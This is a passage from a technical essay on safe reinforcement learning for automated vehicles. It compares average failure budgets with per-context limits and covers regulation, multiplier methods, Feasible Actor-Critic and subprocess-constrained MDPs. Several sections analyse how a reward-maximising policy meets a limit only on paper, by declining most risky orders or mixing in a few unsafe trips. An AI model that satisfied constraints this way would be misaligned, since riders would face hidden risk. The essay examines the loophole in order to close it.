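The ceiling should apply only to trips the vehicle makes. If declined trips count as successes, the vehicle can decline 95% of rainy-night orders at random and drive the other 5% as badly as before. Its recorded failure rate would be 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which meets the ceiling, but each accepted order would still have a one-in-ten chance of failure.

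A ceiling doesn't guarantee fewer failures overall. A vehicle that stops driving on rainy nights can use the budget this frees to drive faster on dry days, and end up with 100 expected failures per 100,000 trips instead of the present 85. An operator who wants the total to fall has to lower $d$ as well. (Enforcing the ceiling during training is a separate problem.)

One way to choose $c$ is to consider a customer who orders only in the worst context. Someone who places 100 orders a year, all on rainy nights, would have ten failures a year with the present vehicle and one every two years at the ceiling. If that is still too many, the ceiling should be lower, and the operator will have to pay for more testing in each context.

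### The case for relying on the average

The average counts every failure equally. Fifty failures on rainy nights are as bad as fifty on dry days if they do the same harm to the same number of people. Someone with an equal chance of being on any of the fleet's trips would want the lowest average, whatever the conditions in which the remaining failures happened.

A ceiling can also direct effort away from where it prevents the most harm. Suppose rainy nights made up ten of every 100,000 trips. At a failure rate of 0.1, they would produce one failure, while dry days would still produce 18. If the engineers could either fix rainy nights or halve the dry-day rate for the same money, the ceiling would require them to fix rainy nights and prevent one failure, even though halving the dry-day rate would prevent about nine.

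The operator could avoid that expense by refusing service in rain at night, but the customers may then do something more dangerous. Suppose a fraction $a$ of them drive to the shop themselves, with a failure rate of $h$. Refusing service increases total harm if

$$a\,h > q_x.$$

For example, if the vehicle's failure rate is 0.006, just above the ceiling, and 80% of customers would drive themselves with a failure rate of 0.01, refusing 1,000 orders prevents six failures and causes eight. Refusal is much easier to defend with the present vehicle, because its failure rate is 0.1 and customers would have to drive extremely badly to do more harm.

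Someone who takes a bus because no robotaxi is available may also be better off. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that robotaxis may draw passengers away from public transport, which is far safer than human-driven cars.

A similar argument supports releasing automated vehicles as soon as they reduce total deaths. Kalra and Groves made this argument in a 2017 RAND report and popularised the idea that vehicles 10% safer than human drivers should go into service without waiting for further improvement.

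### Replies to that case

Koopman and Widen object that the total leaves out who is harmed and how. In one of their hypotheticals, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but everyone they hurt is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. They expect the public to reject both outcomes, and note that courts don't excuse a negligent driver because of lives saved elsewhere.

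These examples show that a lower total isn't always enough, but not how many extra failures elsewhere would be fair in exchange for protecting a particular group. Anyone setting a ceiling has to answer that question. The objection is also stronger where harm is easy to prevent, as at stop signs, than where preventing it would mean ending a useful service.

Another reply concerns differences between individuals. If $p^i_x$ is the share of person $i$'s trips that take place in context $x$, that person's failure rate is

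$$\sum_x p^i_x\, q_x.$$

A night worker who places 20% of their orders on rainy nights and the rest on dry nights has an expected failure rate of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208, about 21 times the budget. If the vehicle just met the 0.005 ceiling on rainy nights, the worker's rate would be 0.0018. When the vehicle meets the ceiling in every context, no customer has an expected failure rate above 0.005, whatever their mix of orders, provided that the rates in each context apply to them.

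A ceiling for each context gives the same protection when the whole fleet's profile changes. If the ceiling is 0.005, the average cost can never exceed 0.005, even if it rains every night. An average that high would still be five times the budget, so the operator has to keep checking the profile.

If the profile is stable and known, the argument about changes no longer applies. The arguments about identifiable people and individual profiles still apply, because a fleet can have the same share of rainy-night trips every year while the same night workers take most of them. Those two arguments become much weaker only if everyone exposed faces roughly the same mix of conditions. Each person's risk is then close to the average, so a ceiling that raises the total makes nearly everyone worse off.

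People outside the vehicle rarely face the same mix of conditions as the fleet. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by the San Francisco Fire Department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The count shows that people in one district can bear much more of the risk than a citywide average suggests. It doesn't show that the vehicles drove worse there, because the Tenderloin is also one of the country's busiest areas for emergency calls.

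### Rules for automated driving

Safety rules for automated driving use two kinds of acceptance criteria. A global criterion compares the system's overall risk with a benchmark, while a scenario-based criterion sets a requirement for a particular situation, such as another car cutting in.

Existing rules for automated vehicles combine an overall limit on risk with requirements for certain scenarios. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision in defined conditions, both require the absence of "unreasonable risk". According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), both define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. A vehicle could therefore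 meet this requirement by being much safer than a human driver by day, even if it were less safe on rainy nights. But both regulations also set technical requirements for certain scenarios, such as speeds and braking rates, and Regulation 157 forbids the system to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions.

The UN's June 2026 rules for fully driverless vehicles leave more to the manufacturer. The draft approved in January requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). It sets no single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers instead have to present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. A co-chair of the drafting group,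 quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

Manufacturers can therefore include per-context limits in a safety case, but a general standard of competent driving doesn't specify what those limits should be. According to a United Nations notice of 30 July 2026, the regulation will apply in every country that is party to the underlying agreement and doesn't object or opt out. The EU generally adopts such UN regulations for vehicle approval, but it can amend them.

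The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human benchmark, calling for safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Koopman and Widen note that the British law commissions, whose 2022 report preceded the Act, had recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

Once a vehicle is on the road, regulators often judge one behaviour at a time. In the United States, NHTSA can order a recall over a specific defect, such as failing to stop at stop signs, regardless of the vehicle's overall crash rate. Koopman and Widen say that banning a vehicle because its overall crash rate is too high would dramatically expand the agency's usual approach.

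### Exposure ratings in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the main international standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, gives rare conditions less weight. Engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, the chance that people can control the situation, and exposure, which is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event would be dangerous. These ratings determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorous development must be.

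If an event has the highest severity and people can hardly control it, its level is D at the highest exposure rating and falls by one letter with each step down. Under the standard's guidance, situations that take up more than 10% of operating time get the highest rating, and those that take up less than 1% get a rating two steps lower. If rainy nights accounted for 0.5% of the delivery vehicle's operating time, a hazard that arose only then would get level B instead of D.

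The standard thus weights risk by frequency, as an average does. But engineers apply it to each hazard separately, so good performance in one situation can't make up for an unacceptable hazard in another. Koopman and Widen note that the standard doesn't explicitly require anyone to add the hazards together. The standard also tells engineers not to divide situations so finely that each gets a low exposure rating. A ceiling for each context instead creates an incentive to merge contexts, since merging can hide a bad one.

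An ASIL isn't a measured failure rate for driving on rainy nights. A camera that works as designed but can't see through heavy rain falls mainly under a related standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of a system's intended design.

### A two-part rule in aviation

The closest precedent for the two-part rule comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which limits the average probability of each type of catastrophic failure on airliners to about one in a billion per flight hour. In 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* added separate limits for some failures that could stay hidden for more than one flight.

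Suppose a hidden fault is present with probability $p$, and a second failure would then cause a catastrophe with probability $q$ per flight hour. The average limit requires

$$p\,q \le 10^{-9}.$$

This would accept a hidden fault with $p = 10^{-6}$ and $q = 10^{-3}$. The few flights with the fault would each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe per hour. The 2024 rule also requires $q$ to be "remote", which means about $10^{-5}$ or less, and $p$ to be at most 1/1,000. A manufacturer can't use both maximum values, because their product would be $10^{-8}$. In the examples in the FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), $q$ must be about $10^{-6}$ when $p$ is 1/1,000, and $p$ must be at most 1/10,000 when $q$ is $10^{-5}$.

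The FAA calls the danger on such a flight specific risk, which a 2006 FAA notice distinguishes from average risk. The FAA justified the new limits by citing accidents and incidents caused partly by weak standards for hidden faults. The industry and government working group that developed the approach recorded seven dissenting opinions on hidden failures in its 2010 report. The report identifies no measurable safety benefit and gives consistency between systems and regulators as the main advantage. The rule is therefore stronger evidence that a two-part limit is workable than that it improves safety.

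Under the guidance, engineers should usually assign a probability of 1 to external conditions for which the aircraft is designed, such as flying on instruments in poor visibility. If a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, they should assess the risk in those phases instead of averaging it over the whole flight. For the delivery vehicle, this would mean comparing the rainy-night rate of 0.1 with the limit, without first multiplying it by 0.005. The FAA allows exceptions, and an appendix lists accepted probabilities for some environmental conditions.

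### Taking a context out of service

If the engineers can't get the rainy-night failure rate below the ceiling, the operator can remove rainy nights from the operational design domain. The vehicle must then decline any trip in those conditions and be able to reach a safe state if rain starts mid-trip after dark. Koopman and Widen argue that a definition of safety for automated vehicles must cover both requirements, because there may be no human driver to notice that conditions have changed.

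Suppose the vehicle fails to recognise a share $u$ of the rainy nights that it enters, and carries on driving. In the rest, it uses a fallback, such as pulling over, that has a failure rate of $f$. To stay under the ceiling on these trips, it needs

$$u\,q_x + (1-u)\,f \le c.$$

With a rainy-night failure rate of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.005, the vehicle must recognise at least 95% of these nights even if the fallback never fails. If the fallback fails 0.3% of the time, the vehicle must recognise about 98%.

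Stopping isn't always safe for a robotaxi. Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis may stop because they can't handle a situation safely, and block an emergency crew. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. In one crash, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then dragged them along the road while pulling over.

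A fallback can also fail for many vehicles at once. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that became stranded when a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the mobile network. Rain reaches a whole fleet at about the same time, so a fallback that works for one vehicle may block a street when twenty use it.

Rainy nights should therefore stay on the list of contexts even after the operator excludes them. To support the ceiling of 0.005, the operator would need about 600 failure-free tests in which rain begins after dark during a trip, including some with several vehicles pulling over on the same street.

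## Training a policy to meet a limit in every context

A limit applied only in the final test doesn't affect what the policy learns. Engineers can also build the limits into training by replacing the single penalty on failures with a separate penalty for each context.

### One constraint and one multiplier per context

With a short list of contexts, the engineers only have to change how training counts cost. To constrain context $x$, they count an episode's cost if the episode takes place in $x$ and count zero otherwise. The average of this new cost over all episodes is $p_x q_x$, so the constraint is

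$$\mathbb{E}\big[C \cdot \mathbf{1}\{X = x\}\big] = p_x q_x \le p_x d_x,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{X = x\}$ equals 1 in context $x$ and 0 elsewhere. Dividing both sides by $p_x$ gives $q_x \le d_x$, which is the per-context limit. For rainy nights with a limit of 0.005, the right-hand side is 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or 2.5 failures per 100,000 trips of all kinds.

This is an ordinary limit on expected cost, so the usual methods for constrained Markov decision processes still work. There are now several constraints, each with its own multiplier $\lambda_x$, and training maximises

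$$\sum_x p_x \big[ R_x(\pi) - \lambda_x \big( C_x(\pi) - d_x \big) \big].$$

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the standard update, in which each multiplier responds only to its own constraint. So $\lambda_x$ for rainy nights doesn't fall when the vehicle drives well on dry days, as the shared multiplier does.

The table shows this for the delivery vehicle, which can accept or decline each rainy-night trip and can drive fast or at normal speed on dry days. The right-hand column keeps the average budget of 0.001 and adds a limit of 0.005 in every context. Declined trips count as trips without a failure.

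| | Average budget only | Average budget and per-context limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy-night trips accepted | 100% | 5% |
| Dry-day trips driven fast | 8% | 35% |
| Price of a failure on a dry day | 5 | 5 |
| Price of a failure on a rainy night | 5 | 10 |
| Expected rainy-night failures per 100,000 trips | 50 | 2.5 |
| Expected failures of all kinds per 100,000 trips | 100 | 100 |
| Extra reward per 100,000 trips | 575 | 337.5 |

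A rainy-night trip earns 1 and fails with probability 0.1, so it is no longer worth accepting once the penalty for a failure reaches 10. The average budget contributes 5 of that penalty and the rainy-night constraint contributes the other 5. Under the limits, the operator loses 41% of the extra reward. The total number of failures doesn't fall, because the policy uses the freed budget to drive fast on more dry days. With only the limits and no average budget, the vehicle would drive fast on every dry day and its average failure rate would rise to about 0.0022.

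### Rare contexts give slow and noisy updates

The calculation above assumes that training finds the right multipliers. This is difficult for rainy nights, because a batch of 1,000 training trips drawn from the operational profile includes only about five on rainy nights.

A policy that fails on exactly 0.5% of rainy-night trips just meets the limit. In 39 batches out of 40, none of the five rainy-night trips fails and the multiplier falls slightly. In the remaining batch, one of the five fails, so the observed failure rate is 20% and the multiplier jumps as if the policy's true rate were 40 times the limit.

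The updates are also small on average. If the vehicle accepts every rainy-night trip, it exceeds the limit there by 0.095, but the constraint weights this by the context's share, which leaves an excess of only 0.000475. With a step size of 1, the multiplier needs about 10,500 updates to rise by 5. With the same excess on dry days, it would need about 60. Dividing the constraint by $p_x$ makes the rainy-night updates 200 times as large, but it increases their noise by the same factor.

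Both problems matter because the multiplier has to adjust as the policy changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can oscillate. A multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy violate the constraint, and one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious. A common refinement also adjusts the multiplier according to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing, but it can't supply information that the batch doesn't contain.

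The same shortage of data also makes the policy harder to train. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), most driving data contribute little to safety training. Most of the useful information comes from a few critical events, so estimates of how to improve the policy have a large variance and can push training in the wrong direction.

The simplest remedy is to train more often in the rare contexts. If a simulator draws a quarter of its trips from each of the four contexts, a batch of 1,000 contains 250 rainy-night trips, and the random error in the estimated rainy-night failure rate falls by a factor of about seven. The per-context constraints need no correction, since each concerns the failure rate within one context, but the reward and the average budget must be reweighted. Each dry-day trip should have a weight of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 and each rainy-night trip a weight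 of 0.005/0.25 = 0.02. Otherwise, training will optimise the vehicle for a city where it rains on half of all night trips.

When engineers can't choose the training conditions, they can reuse stored data. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replays rare, high-impact samples more often than others. This strengthens the training signal but doesn't teach the policy about failures missing from the stored data.

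A longer list of contexts makes the shortage worse. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves that its method works with a number of samples proportional to the number of constraints. Going from four contexts to the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions would multiply that number by 256. The bound for an earlier method grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, but with the square of the number of states.

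*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) presents algorithms that can handle extremely large collections of constraints. They need only a procedure that optimises over the whole collection, so they don't have to go through the constraints one by one. This suits limits for overlapping groups of people, such as older cyclists or children at night. The approach saves computation but doesn't add data for groups that appear in only a few episodes.

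### A network that outputs multipliers

Some conditions, such as rain intensity, road curvature and a pedestrian's distance at the start of an episode, vary continuously and don't divide naturally into a list. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaced the list of multipliers with a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state.

Their constraint applies to every starting state $s$ from which some policy can meet the limit:

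$$v_C^{\pi}(s) \le d,$$

where $v_C^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total cost of an episode that starts in $s$. Training uses four kinds of network. One holds the policy, others estimate future reward and future cost, and the last outputs the multiplier $\lambda(s)$. The policy learns to maximise reward minus $\lambda(s)$ times cost. The multiplier network learns to raise its output where the estimated cost exceeds $d$ and to lower it where the cost is below $d$. In practice both learn from all the states stored during training, including ones in the middle of an episode.

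From some states, no policy can meet the limit. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 8 metres away. The constraint stays violated under any policy, and the multiplier keeps growing. Ma and colleagues therefore treat a multiplier above a chosen threshold as a sign that no policy can meet the limit from that state.

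They tested the method on two simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach targets without hitting obstacles. At most 10% of the robot's actions were allowed to be dangerous, and they called an episode dangerous if it exceeded that share. The table compares their method with three that constrain the average.

| Task | Method | Return | Dangerous actions | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
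| Point-Button | Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Car-Goal | Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |

PPO-Lagrangian's results on Car-Goal show the problem with averages most clearly. It kept the average share of dangerous actions at 9.8%, just within the limit, but still had 47 dangerous episodes in 100. Feasible Actor-Critic had 8, but its return was about a third lower.

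Part of the improvement may come from greater caution everywhere, since Feasible Actor-Critic also had the lowest average in both tasks. A policy that averages 6% will exceed 10% less often than one that averages 10%, even if neither adjusts to the starting state. Ma and colleagues also looked at the expected cost from each state in a batch, which is closer to what the method constrains. About half the states were above the limit with TRPO-Lagrangian, while most were below it with Feasible Actor-Critic.

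*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an independent comparison on two driving simulations. In the first, the car had to follow a route through dense traffic, and each step in which it collided or left the road had a cost of 1. In the second, each step above a speed limit had a cost of 1.

| Method | Success rate in traffic | Cost per episode in traffic | Cost per episode, speed limit |
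|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiplier | 74% | 9.23 | 7.28 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.29 | 7.83 |
| Fixed penalty | 73% | 4.29 | 5.44 |

In traffic, the multiplier network cut the average cost by almost two thirds but also lowered the success rate by six percentage points. It did not help with the speed limit, a simple task where a single multiplier for all states may be enough. These are average costs, so they don't show whether the remaining violations were concentrated in particular conditions.

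The fixed penalty in the last row is a simpler way to enforce the same limits. Instead of learning multipliers, it subtracts

$$\kappa \max\big(0,\ v_C^{\pi}(s) - d\big)$$

from the reward, with the same constant $\kappa$ for every state. Clipping single outcomes told the operator nothing about where failures occur, but this penalty clips the expected cost from each state, so a safe state can't offset a dangerous one. The solution is the same as with separate multipliers, provided that $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest multiplier required. For the delivery vehicle, any $\kappa$ above 10 would do if the limits were the only constraints. *SafeRL-Kit* used 5 and found that results hardly changed once the penalty was large enough.

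### Making the multiplier network stable

The main weakness of Feasible Actor-Critic is unstable training. Ma and colleagues updated the multiplier network less often than the policy and didn't start training it until costs were near the limit, but they still list oscillation as an unsolved problem. In the *SafeRL-Kit* tests, a higher learning rate for the multiplier network could ruin performance.

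Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why oscillations are worse with a multiplier network than with an ordinary multiplier. Because a network generalises, raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby. Later updates can also erase a penalty that the policy still needs, because training data from the area around a hazard become scarce once the policy has learned to avoid it.

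The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network makes two changes. The first is an additional penalty that grows with the square of the violation. If $F(s)$ is the expected cost from state $s$ minus the limit, and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty, a violation affects the policy update as if the multiplier were already $\lambda(s) + \rho F(s)$. With a multiplier of 2, a violation of 0.3 and $\rho = 5$, the effective multiplier is immediately 3.5, whereas an ordinary multiplier would need many updates to reach that value.

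The second change concerns how the network learns. Feasible Actor-Critic nudges the network's parameters in the direction that raises or lowers the multiplier, and the size of the resulting change depends on the shape of the network. The new method first calculates the value that the multiplier should have next,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\ 0\big),$$

and then trains the network to output that value, as in ordinary supervised learning.

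Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs of 4 million steps for each. The method had the best overall combination of return and cost among the eight compared, including a version of Feasible Actor-Critic. When they kept the additional penalty but went back to the old network update, the oscillations came back.

They also mapped the multipliers around obstacles. With the new method, the multipliers near an obstacle rose with the robot's speed, as they should when braking takes longer. At high speed, the older network assigned a high multiplier almost everywhere, which gave the policy very little information about where the danger was.

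The method also provably converges to the best policy that meets every limit if the networks can represent any function exactly, reward is a concave function of the policy and cost a convex one, and each action leads to exactly one next state. Neural-network policies on wet roads satisfy none of these conditions, so the experiments are a better guide than the proof. They use simulated robots and include no results for rare starting conditions. If a multiplier network were trained on the natural mix of trips, still only one training trip in 200 would be on a rainy night.

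### Recomputing the price in every round

A deeper cause of oscillation is that an ordinary multiplier depends on past costs. Pandit and colleagues, who ran the drone experiment mentioned earlier, remove this dependence by recomputing the multiplier from current estimates in every round.

Let $V_t$ be the policy's expected cost in round $t$ and $b$ the budget. Standard methods guarantee that the signed sum stays small, whereas Pandit and colleagues limit the sum of the excesses alone:

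$$\sum_t (V_t - b) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \sum_t \max(V_t - b,\ 0).$$

If a vehicle has a failure rate of 0.0005 per trip for 50,000 trips and 0.0015 for the next 50,000, the differences between its failure rate and a budget of 0.001 sum to zero over all the trips. Summing only the positive differences gives 25, the number of expected failures above the budget in the second half.

Each round of their method is one whole episode, in which the learner sees the conditions and picks one of a few ready-made controllers. It works as follows:

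1. Two prediction models estimate the loss and the cost of each controller in each context.
2. The learner scores each controller by its estimated loss plus a weight times its estimated cost. The best-scoring controller gets the highest probability, and the others get less the further behind they are.
3. By repeated halving, the learner finds the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost within the budget. If the cost is within the budget without any penalty, the weight is zero.
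4. Sometimes the estimated cost jumps from above the budget to below it, because a different controller takes the lead. The learner then mixes the choices on either side of the jump so that the estimated cost equals the budget.
5. After the episode, the learner updates both models with the observed loss and cost.

The weight has a ceiling of $2/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the margin by which some policy can stay below the budget. The ceiling must be at least as high as the required multiplier. When Pandit and colleagues set it lower in their building simulation, discomfort stayed at almost three times the budget.

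On the drone, the two standard methods took about 10,000 episodes to settle, and more than half of their total violation occurred during that time. The new method settled within 1,000. After settling, the standard methods crossed the budget about four times as often as the new method on the drone and nine times as often in the building. Despite its caution, the new method also performed better over 200,000 drone episodes. Its regret, which measures how much worse it tracked the target than the best policy within the budget, was 57, compared with 94 and 88 for the standard methods.

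All these experiments test a budget averaged over contexts, and the six- to ninefold reduction in violations is measured against that kind of budget. The drone's budget, for example, was an average overshoot of 1.75 cm across 600 combinations of starting state and payload. The results don't show how often the method would exceed a limit set for heavy payloads alone.

Pandit and colleagues offer a theorem for limits in every context, but no experiment. The algorithm barely changes, since step 3 now uses the estimated cost in the current context instead of the average. The theorem allows contexts to arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, but requires every context to have an option that stays at least $\delta$ below the limit. In control problems, this option is usually a known fallback controller. Under these conditions, the total excess over $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion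 to $\sqrt{T}$, so the excess per round shrinks towards zero.

That guarantee is weak for rare contexts, because the total covers all contexts together. If the delivery vehicle accepted every rainy-night trip, it would exceed the limit by 0.095 on one trip in 200, which adds an average of only 0.000475 per trip to the total. With two options, accept and decline, the theorem's bound after $T$ trips is always larger than $\sqrt{2T}$, so it can't rule out this behaviour until the vehicle has made at least about 9 million trips. The method may well learn much faster in practice, but an operator shouldn't take the theorem as evidence about rainy nights.

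The method also handles only one constraint at a time, so an operator can't yet use it to combine an average budget with per-context limits. Pandit and colleagues leave support for multiple constraints to future work.

### When no policy can meet the limits

An average budget is usually achievable, because a policy can make up for a bad context by staying further under the budget in others. If the limit applies in every context, a single context where no policy can meet it makes the whole problem infeasible.

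This happens when a context has no safe action. Suppose the vehicle had to complete every order, and even its most careful driving failed on 3% of rainy-night trips. The constraint would stay violated, so its multiplier would grow indefinitely. Driving in other contexts could also get worse, because the same network drives in all of them and the growing penalty would eventually outweigh everything else in training. Ma and colleagues likewise warn that continuing to optimise for states that can't be made safe harms performance.

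A fallback solves this problem if it meets the limit itself. Declining an order before departure has a cost of zero, so the rainy-night limit becomes achievable. For states without any safe option, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) changes the policy's objective from maximising reward within the constraint to minimising the violation. This prevents runaway penalties, but the operator still has to report that the limit isn't met in those states.

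Limits can also be impossible to meet when the policy can't tell two contexts apart. A pedestrian and a reflection on a wet motorway may look the same on camera. Braking hard is right if there is a pedestrian, but dangerous if there is only a reflection and a lorry is close behind. The policy has to respond the same way in both contexts, and there may be no response that meets both limits.

Declining trips helps less here. Suppose, as before, that the vehicle mistakes 50 of every 500 rainy-night trips for dry-night trips. Even if it declines the other 450, five of the 50 fail, which is 1% of all rainy-night trips and twice the limit. The vehicle can't tell those 50 from the 7,000 real dry-night trips, so it can meet the limit only by also declining half of all the trips that look like dry-night trips. That means declining 3,500 real dry-night trips to prevent 2.5 failures. If each trip is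 worth 1, the rainy-night multiplier has to reach about 1,400 before the policy does this, compared with 10 when the vehicle recognises the rain.

A very high multiplier is therefore a reason to look at the sensors before accepting the trained policy. A rain sensor or a weather forecast would cost less than losing half of the night-time business. Training can use weather records to assign each simulated trip to its true context, but the deployed policy needs information that is available on the road.

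### A per-context limit is still an average

The best policy in the earlier table meets the rainy-night limit by accepting 5% of trips and driving them exactly as before. A limit averaged over all orders leaves this loophole open. One in ten accepted trips still fails, but the average is 0.005 because it includes declined orders.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because the constraint applies to the average over rainy nights and a policy that maximises reward will use all the cost that the average allows. Step 4 of Pandit and colleagues' method would produce the same mixture, since it chooses probabilities that make the expected cost equal the limit.

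Dividing rainy nights into smaller contexts doesn't help, because the policy can accept 5% of the trips in each one. The operator can instead apply the limit to accepted trips only. Training then assigns $C - 0.005$ to each accepted trip and zero to each declined one, and requires the average on rainy nights to be at most zero. Each trip at normal speed has an expected value of 0.095, so the vehicle has to decline them all.

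Even this limit is an average over accepted trips. Suppose the engineers add a slow driving mode that fails on only 0.4% of rainy-night trips but earns a reward of 0.3 instead of 1. Its failure rate is 0.1 percentage points below the 0.5% limit, while the 10% rate at normal speed is 9.5 points above it, so 95 slow trips offset one trip at normal speed. The best policy therefore drives one in 96 accepted trips at normal speed. This meets the limit exactly, but about 1% of customers still get a vehicle with a 10% chance of failure.

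### Limits after every history

To rule out such mixtures, the limit has to apply again after the policy has made its choice. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a constraint of this kind. A history $h$ is everything that has happened in an episode so far, meaning the states visited and the actions taken. Whenever a history can occur, the expected cost from that point on must satisfy

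$$V_C^{\pi}(h) \le \theta(s),$$

where $s$ is the current state and $\theta(s)$ is the limit for that state. (Their costs are discounted, which makes little difference in a short episode.)

For the delivery vehicle, one possible history is "rainy night, order accepted, normal speed chosen", and the expected cost from there is 0.1. With a limit of 0.005 in that state, the policy can't choose normal speed on a rainy night, even rarely. It can still choose slow trips, which have an expected cost of 0.004.

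The constraint also stops low cost early in an episode from offsetting high cost later. If a conversation has gone well for an hour and the user then mentions suicide, the earlier hour does not permit the chatbot to give a riskier reply.

#### Why the policy needs a memory

In an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, the best policy can be stationary, meaning that its actions depend only on the current state. Gan and Mandal show with a small example that this is no longer true.

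An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3. In state 3, the policy can choose action $a$, which has no reward or cost, or action $b$, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 for episodes that start in state 1. It is 1 in states 2 and 3.

A stationary policy behaves the same way in state 3 wherever the episode started. If it ever chose $b$ there, an episode from state 1 would have a positive expected cost and break the limit of 0, so it must always choose $a$ and earns no reward. A policy that remembers the starting state can choose $a$ after state 1 and $b$ after state 2. It meets every limit and earns a reward in half of all episodes.

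This is another case of contexts that a policy can't distinguish. The two starts are easy to distinguish at first, but state 3 doesn't show which one the episode began from. A delivery vehicle that carries either parcels or a passenger has the same problem if its policy no longer has that information when the vehicle reaches a junction.

Finding the best stationary policy is hard even if we accept the lost reward. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best one is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle whose variables are each true or false. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, which can be reached by many routes. A stationary policy must behave the same way in that state whichever route led there, just as a variable must have the same value everywhere it appears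 in the puzzle.

The result is relevant to Feasible Actor-Critic, which in practice applies its limit to states throughout an episode and trains a policy without memory. The method may find good policies for particular tasks, as its experiments suggest, but no efficient method of that kind is likely to find the best policy every time.

#### A method that runs in polynomial time

A policy with memory can act on the history of an episode, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the episode's length. Gan and Mandal avoid listing these histories by working out, for each state, which pairs of future reward and future cost a policy can achieve without breaking any later limit.

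The method starts by giving each state a set of every conceivable pair. It then goes through the states repeatedly, keeping a pair only if its cost is within the state's limit and some choice of actions can produce it from pairs still available in the next states. It stops when no more pairs can be removed.

The policy then starts with the pair that has the highest reward. At each step it chooses its action, possibly at random, and a new target pair for whichever state comes next. The policy needs no memory other than this target. In the two-start example, the policy enters state 3 with a target of (0, 0) after state 1 and (1, 1) after state 2, and the target determines whether it chooses $a$ or $b$.

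The method rounds the pairs to a grid to guarantee that the process ends. The resulting policy comes within a chosen $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen $\delta$. For a fixed discount factor, the computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. An operator with a limit of 0.005 would need a $\delta$ much smaller than that, and so a very fine grid.

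#### What stands in the way of using it

The operator has to set a higher limit for emergencies such as skids. Suppose a slow trip on a rainy night has a one-in-1,000 chance of a skid, and half of all skids end in a failure. Skids add only 0.0005 to the trip's failure rate. But if the limit of 0.005 also applied during a skid, the policy would have to avoid any chance of skidding, so it would decline every rainy-night trip. The operator also has to decide for each state whether the danger there comes from bad luck or from an earlier choice the policy should not have made.

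Gan and Mandal's method also requires a complete model of the environment, with a finite number of states and known probabilities for the outcomes of each action. They demonstrate it on a problem with four states and five actions, where it finished after 37 rounds. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of kinds of cost. They leave large problems and learning from experience to future work.

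A delivery vehicle's camera images and continuous movements are far more than this method can handle. The operator could still apply it to a small model of the main decisions, such as whether to accept an order, which driving mode to use and when to pull over, and leave steering to a separately trained policy. The failure rates in that model would have to come from tests in each context, and any error in them would carry over to the limits.

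## Training against the worst context

Instead of giving each context its own multiplier, engineers can constrain a single number, the highest conditional cost in any context. With 0-or-1 costs, this worst-context constraint is

$$\max_x q_x \le c,$$

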